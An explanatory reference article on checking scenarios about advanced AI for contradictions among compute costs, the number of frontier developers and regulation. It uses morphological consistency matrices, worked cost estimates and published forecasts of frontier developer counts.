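# Checking AI scenarios for contradictions between compute needs, number of developers and regulation

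## Scenarios and the three assumptions that must fit together

A scenario of advanced AI describes one way the technology and the world around it might develop over several years. Governments, think tanks and companies write scenarios in sets so that readers can compare possible futures. Many scenarios rest on three assumptions about how much computing power the best systems need, how many organisations can build them, and how the law treats those organisations. Each assumption can be reasonable on its own but contradict the others. Checking a scenario for consistency means looking for these contradictions before anyone relies on it.

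Suppose a scenario has twenty companies building AI at the frontier of capability, each needing a government licence for any large training run, and the licensing works. Whether these assumptions fit together depends on why there are so many companies. If frontier systems have become cheap to build, training one may take too little computing for a regulator to notice, and there are probably other developers who never applied for a licence. If they are still expensive, the regulator can easily find the work, but the scenario is incomplete without an account of who pays for twenty such programmes. Some version of this scenario may hold up, but "many developers, well regulated" leaves out the details needed to show that it does.

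Another scenario might have one company lead the world for years, even though its rivals can copy any system it builds within six months and at a small fraction of the cost. Rivals that made such copies would be no more than six months behind, so the leader would have no lasting monopoly. For the lead to last, something must stop them from making copies they could afford, such as a law, an embargo on chips, or secrecy about the leader's best models. The scenario may be coherent if it names this obstacle, but it is incomplete otherwise.

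Analysts can find such conflicts systematically with a consistency matrix or cross-impact analysis. A consistency matrix is a table that pairs each assumption with every other and records whether the two can coexist. Cross-impact analysis estimates how strongly each assumption promotes or hinders the others.

### What a scenario set is for

A scenario set is a group of alternative descriptions of the future that people use together. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the British government's foresight team wrote for policymakers, contains five. The Office attaches no probabilities to them and says they are not predictions. Their main use is stress-testing, in which a department checks how a plan would fare in each of the five futures and changes it where it fails.

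An impossible scenario makes this exercise unreliable without anyone noticing. The department may change a good plan because it fails in that scenario or, worse, accept a bad plan because it passes.

The British scenarios leave out any action by the British government, because that is what their users want to test. The same logic applies to regulation in general. A ministry considering a licensing law can decide whether to require licences, but it has to take the cost of computing and the number of developers as given. It can use a consistency check to find out in which of these circumstances its law could work at all.

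Scenario writers usually choose their assumptions one at a time. The Government Office for Science picked out six "critical uncertainties", meaning important factors that are hard to foresee, described a low and a high extreme for each, and then combined them. One reason to work in this order is that few people can speak about every factor. A chip engineer can say something useful about the cost of computing in 2030, a competition economist about the shape of the market, and a lawyer about which bills might pass. Treating the factors separately also keeps the range of scenarios wide, since writers who begin with what usually goes together tend to reproduce the present. However, the combined assumptions can conflict, because whoever set the extremes for one factor was not looking at the others. Some scenario writers do describe how the factors are linked. The Centre for Future Generations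 (CFG), a Brussels think tank, expects developers who let anyone download their models to fall behind in fast-moving futures, partly because governments will want control.

### Training compute and running compute

"Compute" means computing power. Most of the compute used directly to make an AI model goes into training, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over a huge number of small steps. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in that process, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. This total is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

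The totals are hard to picture. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns such a figure into money:

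cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves during the run. Denain and Wu assume a chip that peaks at just under 10^15 FLOP per second. At a utilisation of one quarter and a rental price of $2 an hour, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on that chip takes about 560 million chip-hours and costs about $1.1 billion. Their ranges for ordinary training, 15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, give costs from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion.

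Running compute, usually called inference compute, is what a finished model uses each time it answers a question or works on a task. The developer pays for training once per model, but pays for inference as long as anyone uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between serving its users and research and development, which includes training.

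A scenario that specifies only that "AI needs a lot of compute" doesn't distinguish training compute from inference compute, and the two can vary independently. A small company might train a frontier system and still lack the chips to offer it to a hundred million customers. Inference compute also affects capability, because a model that reasons longer before answering tends to give better answers. Two developers with equal training compute can therefore field systems of unequal strength.

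### Why leading costs more than following

A company trying to build the world's best AI system does not know in advance how to do it. It tries ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases before starting the final training run for its product. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models.

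A later entrant can skip part of the search by reading publications, picking up rumours and studying how the leader's model behaves. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes an early case in which the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

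If followers save on exploration, final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute than of the leader's. Denain and Wu looked for this in two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, against 9.6% for OpenAI, which fits the prediction. Z.ai's was 12.3%, much closer to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide error bars, the evidence is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu acknowledge.

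Catching up also takes less training compute over time, because better algorithms and data reduce the amount needed to reach a given level of capability. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, measures this reduction for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the post fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Each line rests on few points, and one implied a fall of nearly 30,000-fold, which led a critic in the comments to call the method unreliable. The critic agreed, however, that the older estimate of threefold a year is too low for catching up. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch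 AI's article estimates about 10-fold for software progress in general, with an interval from 2 to 50.

If the requirement falls by a steady factor g each year, a follower who starts six months late needs 1/√g of the leader's training compute. That is 25% at 16-fold a year, 22% at 20-fold and 13% at 60-fold. For the follower to need less than a tenth, the requirement would have to fall more than 100-fold a year. The central estimates are all below that rate, though the upper end of the LessWrong author's range is above it.

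Counting the compute used for exploration changes the answer. If the leader divides its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, then at the 20-fold rate a follower with MiniMax's spending habits would need a little under 10% of the leader's total research compute, and one with Z.ai's would need about 17%. These rough estimates treat money as a stand-in for FLOP, but the two companies fall on opposite sides of a one-tenth threshold, so a scenario should specify whether its compute figures include exploration.

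Making it cheaper for followers to catch up does not slow the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The "access effect" lets developers with smaller budgets reach a given capability. The "performance effect" lets a given budget buy more capability than before, and the largest investor still has the largest budget. By the time a follower matches the leader's earlier capability, the leader may have advanced well beyond it.

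### A grid of 27 combinations

The small grid below illustrates the checking methods. It was made for this reference and does not come from a published scenario set. It has three variables (uncertain features that differ between scenarios), each with three possible values.

| Variable | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | C1: costly to lead and to follow | Only a very large budget can train a frontier system, and six months later a match still takes a tenth or more of the leader's training compute |
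| Compute | C2: costly to lead, cheap to follow | Leading takes the same very large budget, but six months later a match takes under a tenth of the leader's training compute |
| Compute | C3: cheap to lead | An ordinary mid-sized company can afford the training compute for a frontier system |
| Developers | A1: one durable leader | One developer stays at least 12 months ahead of all others for three years or more |
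| Developers | A2: a few | Two to ten frontier developers exist |
| Developers | A3: many | More than ten frontier developers exist |
| Regulation | R1: disclosure only | Developers must reveal how they manage risk, but need no permission to train |
| Regulation | R2: effective national compute licensing | A state demands official permission for training above a set amount of compute, and developers there rarely train frontier systems in breach of the rule |
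| Regulation | R3: effective international limit | States jointly cap the compute of a training run, and developers rarely train frontier systems in breach of the cap |

A combination takes one value from each of the three variables, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The opening example of the twenty licensed companies contains A3 and R2, and the monopolist with cheap imitators combines A1 with C2.

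The compute variable counts only training compute, since the licences and limits in the grid apply to training. It has no value for "cheap to lead, costly to follow", because a follower can at worst repeat what the leader did, and that should cost about the same the second time. As a rough guide to the line between C1 and C2, a tenth of the Grok 4 run would cost about $110 million on the assumptions above. By comparison, MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined.

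In the second variable, a frontier developer is an organisation whose best system is less than 12 months behind the best in the world. The definition of a durable leader uses the same 12 months so that, while one developer is that far ahead, no other counts as being at the frontier. A lead of this size that lasts only a year or two fits none of the three values, because the grid covers only lasting arrangements.

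Among the assumptions about regulation, disclosure most closely matches current law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 lets frontier companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, while public bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

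The grid's three values for regulation do not cover every proposal. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes, among other things, that American companies devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, to serving outside customers, which would slow research without capping any single training run. Another of its options would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended. Neither is a licence or a limit on training compute, so anyone testing them would have to add a value to the grid.

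### What loose wording hides

The word "licensing" by itself describes only a statute, which can exist with one developer or fifty, whether a training run costs a billion dollars or ten thousand, and even if everyone evades it. No fact about compute or developers can contradict it, so we learn nothing when it passes a consistency check.

Licensing is "effective" if developers comply as a rule. For that to happen, somebody must be able to notice a large unlicensed run, and the offender must have something to lose. How hard it is to notice a run depends on how much hardware it takes and how many organisations are capable of one, so the assumption that licensing is effective can contradict the rest of a scenario.

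Under this definition, a developer who trains a frontier system with less compute than the threshold does not breach the rule. A rule can therefore be effective in the grid's sense and still miss the systems its drafters had in mind, if the compute needed to train them drops below the threshold. The regulator's workload also depends on the amount chosen for "training above a set amount". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26.

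Real policy can be just as vague while it is being developed. In July 2026 the US government was close to finishing a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the voluntary scheme was truly voluntary. A scenario written that month with the assumption "the United States reviews frontier models" would have been compatible with almost any future.

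"Many developers" has the same weakness until someone specifies how far behind the leader a developer may be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with the best closed models on public sale. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Judged by these models, neither company is at the frontier if the permitted lag is two months, only Moonshot is at four months, and both are at the grid's 12 months. Raschka notes that the true lags may be longer, because the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Using a different index, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average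 of four months since January.

The count also depends on the cutoff when it is set by compute instead of time. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a year will use at least a given fraction of the largest training run's compute. The median is 7 models for a cutoff of about a third, 15 for a tenth, and 21 or 22 for about a thirtieth. Loosening the cutoff alone triples the count, although these are counts of models, and one company can train several.

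Some wording is loose because a single value combines several claims. On the Government Office for Science's scale for distribution and access, the top score means that "many companies and countries compete at the frontier", that open and closed systems are about equally capable, and that everyone can afford the best ones. The scale is deliberately broad because departments with very different concerns use the same set of scenarios. But one of these claims can be true without the others. For example, twenty developers might all keep their models closed, and a monopolist might sell cheaply. If another assumption in the scenario rules out twenty developers, a reader can still defend the high score by pointing to the low prices. Using a separate variable for each claim prevents this but creates more combinations to check.

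## How a consistency matrix rules out combinations

Each added variable multiplies the number of combinations. *Improving Scenario-Technique by a Semi-Automatized Consistency Assessment Based on Pattern Recognition* (Gräßler, Scholle and Thiele, 2020) describes an exercise in which students worked with thirteen variables of three values each and three variables of two. These give almost 12.8 million combinations, far more than anyone could read, but only 948 pairs of values from different variables. In the exercise, 56 teams filled in a matrix of those pairs. If a pair is contradictory, every combination that contains it can be discarded.

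### Zwicky and Rhyne

The idea of laying out all combinations comes from Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1948 he listed the features in which telescopes can differ, such as the recording device and how light interacts with the optical parts, and wrote the possible values of each in a row. Each combination of one value from every row describes a telescope. Zwicky went through the combinations, discarding the impossible ones and looking for strange ones that might work. A later table of propulsion systems had six variables and 576 combinations. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015) tell this history in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* and point out that checking every combination this way is feasible only for small tables.

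Russell Rhyne, who worked with the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, applied the approach to scenarios under the name "field anomaly relaxation". Álvarez and Ritchey credit him with the practice of checking the complete matrix of pairs. The online guide *Field Anomaly Relaxation* quotes the yes-or-no question Rhyne asked about each pair: "Can we think of a pattern within which these two factors might coexist?" A single imaginable case is enough for a yes, so ruling out a pair is a strong claim, but a yes gives little reason to expect the two factors to occur together.

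Zwicky, too, used only "possible" and "impossible". Both men worked by hand, which was hard enough with two verdicts.

### The procedure

Tom Ritchey, a Swedish methodologist who has directed more than 100 such projects, set out the modern version. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) illustrates it with a model of how prepared Swedish rescue services were for hazardous materials accidents.

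1. Choose the variables and list the values of each. The Swedish model has five variables, including the level of planning, the level of training and the equipment available.
2. For each pair of variables, ask whether they constrain each other directly. They do if some value of one cannot coexist with some value of the other, for a reason that concerns these two variables alone. If they don't, leave that block of the matrix blank and treat all its pairs as compatible.
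3. In each remaining block, take the pairs of values one at a time and ask whether the two can coexist. A rescue service with a full preparedness plan can certainly have a broad training programme. Ritchey's working group judged that it could not have basic education only.
4. Write down the reason for each verdict at once, unless it is obvious.
5. Delete every combination that contains an excluded pair. Software normally does this.

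The order of the two values doesn't matter in the third step. If a full plan can coexist with broad training, the reverse is also true, so the analyst only needs to fill in half the table. Cross-impact methods need both halves because they score each value's influence on the other separately. An analyst may still use a causal argument to judge consistency, for example that one value would soon destroy the other.

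In practice the second and third steps overlap, because people often cannot tell whether two variables constrain each other until they have gone through the pairs. On the first attempt, the group also tends to find that some values are too vague to judge, as "licensing" alone would be, which is why Ritchey calls the assessment a "garbage detector". The group then returns to the first step and rewrites those values.

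Ritchey wants the group to give reasons both for ruling a pair out and for leaving it open, because clients will ask why one pair is impossible and ask for an example of another. The group's members may come from different fields and use the same word differently, so Ritchey wants an outside facilitator with no stake in the result to ask the questions. Written reasons matter even more when the facts change quickly, as they do with AI, because someone who rereads the matrix a year later can check whether the price or law behind an exclusion still holds.

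Judging pairs can miss conflicts among three or more elements. Suppose three planned data centres each need 40% of a region's spare electricity. Any two can operate together, but not all three. Rhyne therefore added a second filter, in which people read each surviving combination as a whole and asked whether it made sense.

### Counting combinations and cells

If the N variables have v₁, v₂, … v_N values, then

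combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

cells = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over all pairs of variables i and j

The Swedish model has four variables with four values and one with three, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 768 combinations. Its five variables form ten pairs. Six pairs join two four-value variables and have 16 cells each. The other four include the three-value variable and have 12 cells each. The matrix therefore has 96 + 48 = 144 cells, less than a fifth of the number of combinations.

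The grid of compute, developers and regulation, with its 27 combinations, has three pairs of variables with nine cells each, which also makes 27 cells. Judging the pairs therefore takes as many verdicts as judging the combinations directly. The saving appears as variables are added:

| Variables with three values each | Cells to judge | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 54 | 81 |
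| 5 | 90 | 243 |
| 7 | 189 | 2,187 |
| 10 | 405 | 59,049 |

With three variables of two values each, checking the matrix would take more work than checking every combination, because the matrix has 12 cells and there are only 8 combinations. For large problems, the matrix saves a great deal of work. Ritchey (2009) notes in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* that 100,000 combinations may require no more than a few hundred judgments about pairs of values.

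The matrix can be useful even for a small grid, because a question about two values is easier to answer than one about three. The matrix is also easier to revise. Every pair in the grid occurs in three combinations, one for each value of the third variable, so a new fact about one pair updates all three. In the Swedish model, excluding one pair of values from two four-value variables deletes 48 combinations.

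Two exclusions can delete the same combination. If an analyst excludes one value of compute paired with one value of developers, and the same value of compute paired with one value of regulation, each exclusion deletes three combinations. One combination contains both pairs, so the two exclusions delete five in total. An analyst therefore cannot work out how many combinations remain just by counting the excluded cells.

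### Logical, empirical and normative exclusions

Ritchey distinguishes three kinds of reason for excluding a pair of values. A logical exclusion follows from the meaning of the words. For example, a scenario set could have an extra variable for the size of training runs, with "developers routinely train frontier systems with ten times the internationally permitted compute" as one of its values. That value contradicts the grid's effective international limit, under which developers rarely breach the cap, and no discovery about chips or treaties could make the two compatible.

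Ritchey argues that a logical contradiction between variables can reveal a real conflict, though some modellers see it as a sign that the variables overlap and that the overlap should have been removed earlier. He gives an example from Swedish planning for bomb shelters in the 1990s. One variable came from a feasibility study and included the option of building shelters only in the largest cities. Another came from a government programme and included the option of equal shelter quality for everyone. Removing either variable would have hidden the conflict between the two plans.

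An empirical exclusion depends on what we know about the world. On the assumptions used earlier, training a model on the scale of Grok 4 takes about 560 million chip-hours, or about 640 years on a hundred chips. An analyst can therefore exclude the pair "frontier training takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP" and "developers train frontier systems on a hundred chips within a year". The two statements do not contradict each other in meaning, and chips 640 times as fast would make them compatible. Ritchey's example is that nobody can prevent earthquakes, at least not yet. An empirical exclusion should include its evidence and a date, especially in AI, where costs fall quickly.

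A normative exclusion rules out a combination because people consider it unacceptable. A member of a working group might want to exclude the combination of one durable leader and disclosure-only regulation because they believe no government should leave such a powerful company without a licensing regime. That may be a good argument for licensing, but a government might still choose not to introduce it.

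Ritchey divides normative reasons into practical and ethical ones. The Swedish fire chiefs made a practical judgement when they said that a rescue service could own specialised equipment without training its staff to use it, but that supplying the equipment in that case would be bad policy. The objection to an unlicensed monopolist could be practical or ethical, depending on whether the speaker expects accidents or considers that kind of private power wrong in itself.

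The distinction affects how people later use the scenarios. Suppose the working group records the normative objection to the monopolist as an empirical exclusion. A ministry that receives the scenarios finds none in which one company leads for years under disclosure rules alone, and concludes that this cannot happen. It therefore never tests its plans against a case that its own staff considered dangerous. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, accepts normative constraints only if analysts use them carefully and label them clearly.

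Normative objections can rule out options when the variable is a choice. A ministry comparing its own policy options can strike out those it considers unacceptable, since it will not adopt them. But the grid of 27 combinations describes what could happen, including what governments could do badly, so a normative objection is no reason to delete a combination.

### Three marks

Computer support made it practical to use more than two verdicts, and Ritchey normally uses three. They correspond closely to the verdicts "compatible", "strained" and "excluded":

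| Ritchey's mark | Ritchey's meaning | Verdict on the grid | Effect on a combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Possible, a good fit | Compatible | It stays |
| K | Possible but not optimal, on the boundary | Strained | It stays, with a stated condition |
| X | Impossible | Excluded | It goes |

The middle verdicts differ slightly. Ritchey's K covers pairs that are unlikely, far-fetched or debatable, while "strained" also requires the analyst to name the condition under which the two values could coexist. For the monopolist with cheap imitators, for instance, the analyst has to name an obstacle to the copying. Ritchey's software also allows extra flags, such as "possible, but it requires a policy decision from higher-ups", which are closer to a stated condition than K is.

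People seem to want a middle answer even where the method has none. Duczynski's *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures* describes scenarios built for the headquarters of Australia's special forces. Each cell in the matrix is meant to say yes or no, but five say "Y/N".

A combination with two strained pairs has two conditions, which may conflict with each other. One might require the leading developer to keep its methods secret, while the other might require all developers to publish theirs. Every pair of values would pass, but the combination would still fail. Anyone reviewing the combination as a whole therefore also needs to check whether its conditions are compatible.

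### Common errors

Ritchey warns most about constraining two variables twice. Suppose a group thinks that cheap compute usually leads to many developers, and that a regulator cannot supervise many developers. It then excludes cheap compute together with effective licensing, because there would be too many developers to supervise. This also excludes the combination of cheap compute, effective licensing and few developers, to which that reason does not apply. If cheap compute conflicts with licensing directly, for example because small training runs are hard to notice, the group should judge the pair on that ground.

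If both links had no exceptions, the third exclusion would do no immediate harm. Cheap compute would always mean many developers, and many developers would always rule out effective licensing, so the first two exclusions would already have deleted every combination that the third covers. But if someone later revised one of the first two verdicts, the third would still delete combinations for a reason that no longer held.

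Gräßler and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to save work. Their program fills in missing entries in a matrix based on how two variables each relate to a third. If extreme weather and public fear of it both go with climate change, the program records that they go with each other. This may be a good guess about a tendency, but by Ritchey's rule it records an indirect link as a direct one, and it would be a poor basis for calling a pair impossible.

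Another error is false precision. Ten verdicts are too many if the group can only distinguish three. A variable can also have too many values. On the central estimates given earlier, a follower six months behind needs between 13% and 25% of the leader's training compute. Dividing that range into five bands would create distinctions that nobody could judge. Ritchey suggests starting with the more detailed list of values and using the assessment to decide how detailed it should be. If two neighbouring values receive the same verdicts throughout the matrix, the group can merge them. If the verdicts on a value often depend on how it is interpreted, the group should split it.

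The last error is to leave a value with no compatible value in another variable. Suppose someone adds a fourth variable to the grid, "who issues the licences?", with the values "a national agency" and "an international body". Neither fits disclosure-only regulation, which has no licences, so the group would have to exclude both pairs. That would remove every scenario with disclosure-only regulation, although nothing is wrong with those scenarios. Ritchey's remedy is to add a value such as "none of the above" or "not relevant", and the software requires one whenever a value is incompatible with every value of another variable.

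### How many combinations survive

In most of the models Ritchey discusses, 1% to 10% of the combinations survive. Duczynski's seven variables gave 14,400 combinations, of which 403 (2.8%) survived. In a passage Duczynski quotes, Rhyne reported that far fewer survive, because comparing pairs normally removes about 999 combinations in 1,000 and reading whole patterns removes about half of the rest.

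These shares depend heavily on the number of variables. A combination contains one cell from every pair of variables, and it survives only if none of those cells is excluded. Suppose a group excludes a fifth of all cells, scattered at random, regardless of the number of variables. With three variables there are three pairs, and 0.8³ or about 51% of the combinations survive. With five variables there are ten pairs and about 11% survive, and with seven there are 21 pairs and under 1% survive.

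Exclusions in real matrices usually follow a pattern. When the values run from low to high, as in the Swedish model, the conflicts tend to be between opposite extremes. Several exclusions then rule out the same combinations, so more of the others survive. About a quarter of the 334 cells in Duczynski's matrix are exclusions. If these had been scattered at random, they would have left roughly 40 combinations instead of 403.

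The grid of 27 is therefore likely to keep more than Ritchey's usual share, which would be two combinations at most, because it has few variables and concerns the future. Ritchey finds that long-term scenario models often keep a large share of their combinations, because it is hard to rule out with confidence what might happen over a long period. The high share reflects ignorance, and adding doubtful exclusions just to reduce it would be a mistake. Survival in such a model is also weak evidence for a scenario, because it means only that nobody found a decisive objection to any of its pairs.

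### Graded scales

Scenario writers in the German-speaking countries usually replace the verdicts with a numerical scale. Gräßler and colleagues describe a scale from 1 (total inconsistency) to 5 (high consistency) and report that users can hardly tell a 4 from a 5. Seeve and Vilkkumaa use a scale from −3 to 3 in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (2022). Citing Olaf Tietje, they describe −2 to 2 as more common, and they consider that range sufficient when every variable has only two or three values.

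The analyst combines the scores of all the pairs in a combination, for example by averaging them, so high scores can offset low ones. In Seeve and Vilkkumaa's example of an electricity company, new competitors arrive from other industries while few customers switch supplier and digital technology advances slowly. The three pairs score −3, −3 and 3, so the combination gets a low average of −1. With more variables, a single conflict may barely lower the average. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and if 44 of them score 1 and one scores −3, the average is still 0.91.

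The method of Roland Scholz and Tietje, as the course page *Formative Scenario Analysis* presents it, deals with this by using both rules. Students add up the scores of each scenario for an imaginary fishing lake, then drop every scenario that contains an inconsistent pair, whatever its total. Seeve and Vilkkumaa mention that giving the worst pairs a score of minus infinity has the same result.

They also object that such strict rules may discard an interesting combination because of one conflict that somebody merely perceived. This objection is reasonable when the low score means "I find this hard to imagine", but not when the two values contradict each other by definition, since agreement among the other variables cannot remove that contradiction. Marking doubtful pairs as "strained" largely addresses the objection, because those pairs are kept with their conditions attached and only firm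 conflicts rule out combinations.

Scores are most useful when too many combinations survive. If 1% of the 12.8 million combinations in the student exercise survived, someone would still have to choose among about 128,000. Seeve and Vilkkumaa rank combinations by average score, then look for the smallest group of high-scoring ones that includes every value of every variable at least once. This is unnecessary for a grid with 27 combinations. Ranking by average score also favours futures in which everything fits together well, although some of the futures most worth preparing for are awkward and merely possible.

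## Can the cost of compute and the number of developers be chosen separately?

Scenario writers can usually choose the cost of compute and the number of developers separately, but some pairs need an explanation. Of the nine pairs in the grid, five are compatible, three are strained and one is excluded based on evidence as of December 2026.

| | A1: one durable leader | A2: a few | A3: many |
|---|---|---|---|
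| **C1: costly to lead and to follow** | Compatible | Compatible | Strained: more than ten developers must find the money |
| **C2: costly to lead, cheap to follow** | Strained: something other than the cost of training must stop every rival | Compatible | Compatible |
| **C3: cheap to lead** | Excluded | Strained: something other than training compute must keep newcomers out | Compatible |

### How high cost limits entry

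A new developer needs capital, chips and electricity. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) puts the computing cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million, and cites a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. On the assumptions used earlier, Grok 4 cost about $1.1 billion in 2025. Some strong models cost far less. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

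A developer that can afford the compute must also get enough chips to run at once. Grok 4's 560 million chip-hours would occupy about 256,000 chips for three months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) predicts that leading American companies will soon have data centres that contain millions of chips and cost tens of billions of dollars each. Export controls and weaker domestic chip production limit how many chips Chinese companies can get, although they can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

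All developers share a limited supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) presents three scenarios for 2030. The researchers added up the power that all the training runs in each scenario would need. The total was initially unreasonably high in two of them, so they lowered the investment they had assumed. Even after this correction, the largest computing cluster in the middle scenario costs $200 billion.

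An analyst can calculate how many developers a given supply of compute has room for. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use the share of a year's training compute that goes into the single largest run. If the share is a half, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it is a twentieth, at most twenty can. Followers need less compute than the leader, so more of them fit. Let s be the largest run's share, and f the fraction of that run's compute that each of the other frontier developers needs. If every developer trains one model a year, then

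number of developers ≤ 1 + (1 − s) ÷ (f × s)

The fraction f depends on how far behind the leader a developer may be. If the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, the median estimate given earlier, a developer six months behind needs a quarter of the leader's compute. One almost 12 months behind needs about a sixteenth and still counts as a frontier developer in the grid.

| Year | Largest run's share | Room for developers level with the leader | Room if the others are six months behind | Room if the others are almost 12 months behind |
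|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 78% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2020 | 46% | 2 | 5 | 19 |
| 2024 | 10% | 10 | 37 | 145 |

The shares come from Kumar and Manning, who treat 2018 as an outlier. The other numbers are upper limits, because they are based on the assumption that frontier developers use all the remaining compute. That assumption is close to true, since about 90% of training compute in 2023 went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

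If compute is as concentrated as it was in 2020, a scenario can have more than ten developers only if many of them are well over six months behind. If it is as concentrated as in 2024, the scenario can have several times that number. A shortage of compute therefore rules out having many developers only when one run takes a large part of the world's supply.

### How many frontier developers there are

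Kumar and Manning expected a growing number of developers to train at the largest scales. In April 2025 they forecast that 32 to 64 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, and 51 to 119 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI had identified 33 by about the middle of 2025, already enough to reach the bottom of the 2025 range. For 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning forecast 3 to 11 models by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that three had passed that threshold by July: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4.

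The forecast for 2026 is much harder to check because almost none of the models released that year has a training compute estimate in Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of leading models.

Counts of large models are also a poor guide to the number of developers. The 33 models came from twelve organisations, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the strongest Chinese developers, are not on the list because their models for which Epoch AI has estimates used about 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the list's threshold.

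Test scores give a count closer to the grid's definition. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. At the end of May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the best score in its comparison, about 147.3. Any developer that had beaten this score by the end of May 2026 was less than 12 months behind the frontier. At least eight had done so: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI. xAI beat it by less than 0.2 points.

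By December 2026 the number of frontier developers may have passed ten. Amazon joined the group with Ergo, which Raschka places about six months behind the best closed model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the developers whose models Moonshot had just overtaken on another index. If the original eight have kept pace, these three bring the total to eleven. That puts the present on the border between "a few" and "many", and a scenario writer who thinks more than ten frontier developers is far off is probably using a stricter definition than being within 12 months of the best model.

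### Who could pay for more than ten

A scenario with high costs and many developers needs a source of funding for them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-run course of open models depends more on economics than on ability. The same is true of an eleventh frontier developer, whose revenue may never cover the cost of training if ten others already sell something better.

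Large companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and Xiaomi can pay for compute with money from their other businesses. This probably explains much of why there are so many developers now, but a parent company could stop paying if returns take too long.

Investors can also pay for compute, and then high costs and many developers may occur together. In Epoch AI's three scenarios for 2030, the largest cluster costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion, and the number of notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute is 3, 11 and 56 respectively. Both figures rise because a third factor, investors' confidence in AI, increases the size of the largest run and the number of organisations that can afford a big one. An analyst who excluded C1 with A3 because "high cost means few developers" would rule out the $1 trillion scenario.

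Governments might also fund national developers for security or prestige, even if those developers earn nothing. The grid's third value would require more than ten states, or a few states with several developers each, to keep paying as costs rose. Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push for advanced AI, but one country's plan is far from enough.

Developers could also pool their compute. If a training run takes three months, one cluster as large as the leader's could complete four full-sized runs a year, or forty runs a tenth of that size. A publicly owned cluster could therefore serve more than ten developers in turn. They would have to train separate systems, because ten companies that pool their chips to build a single model count as one developer.

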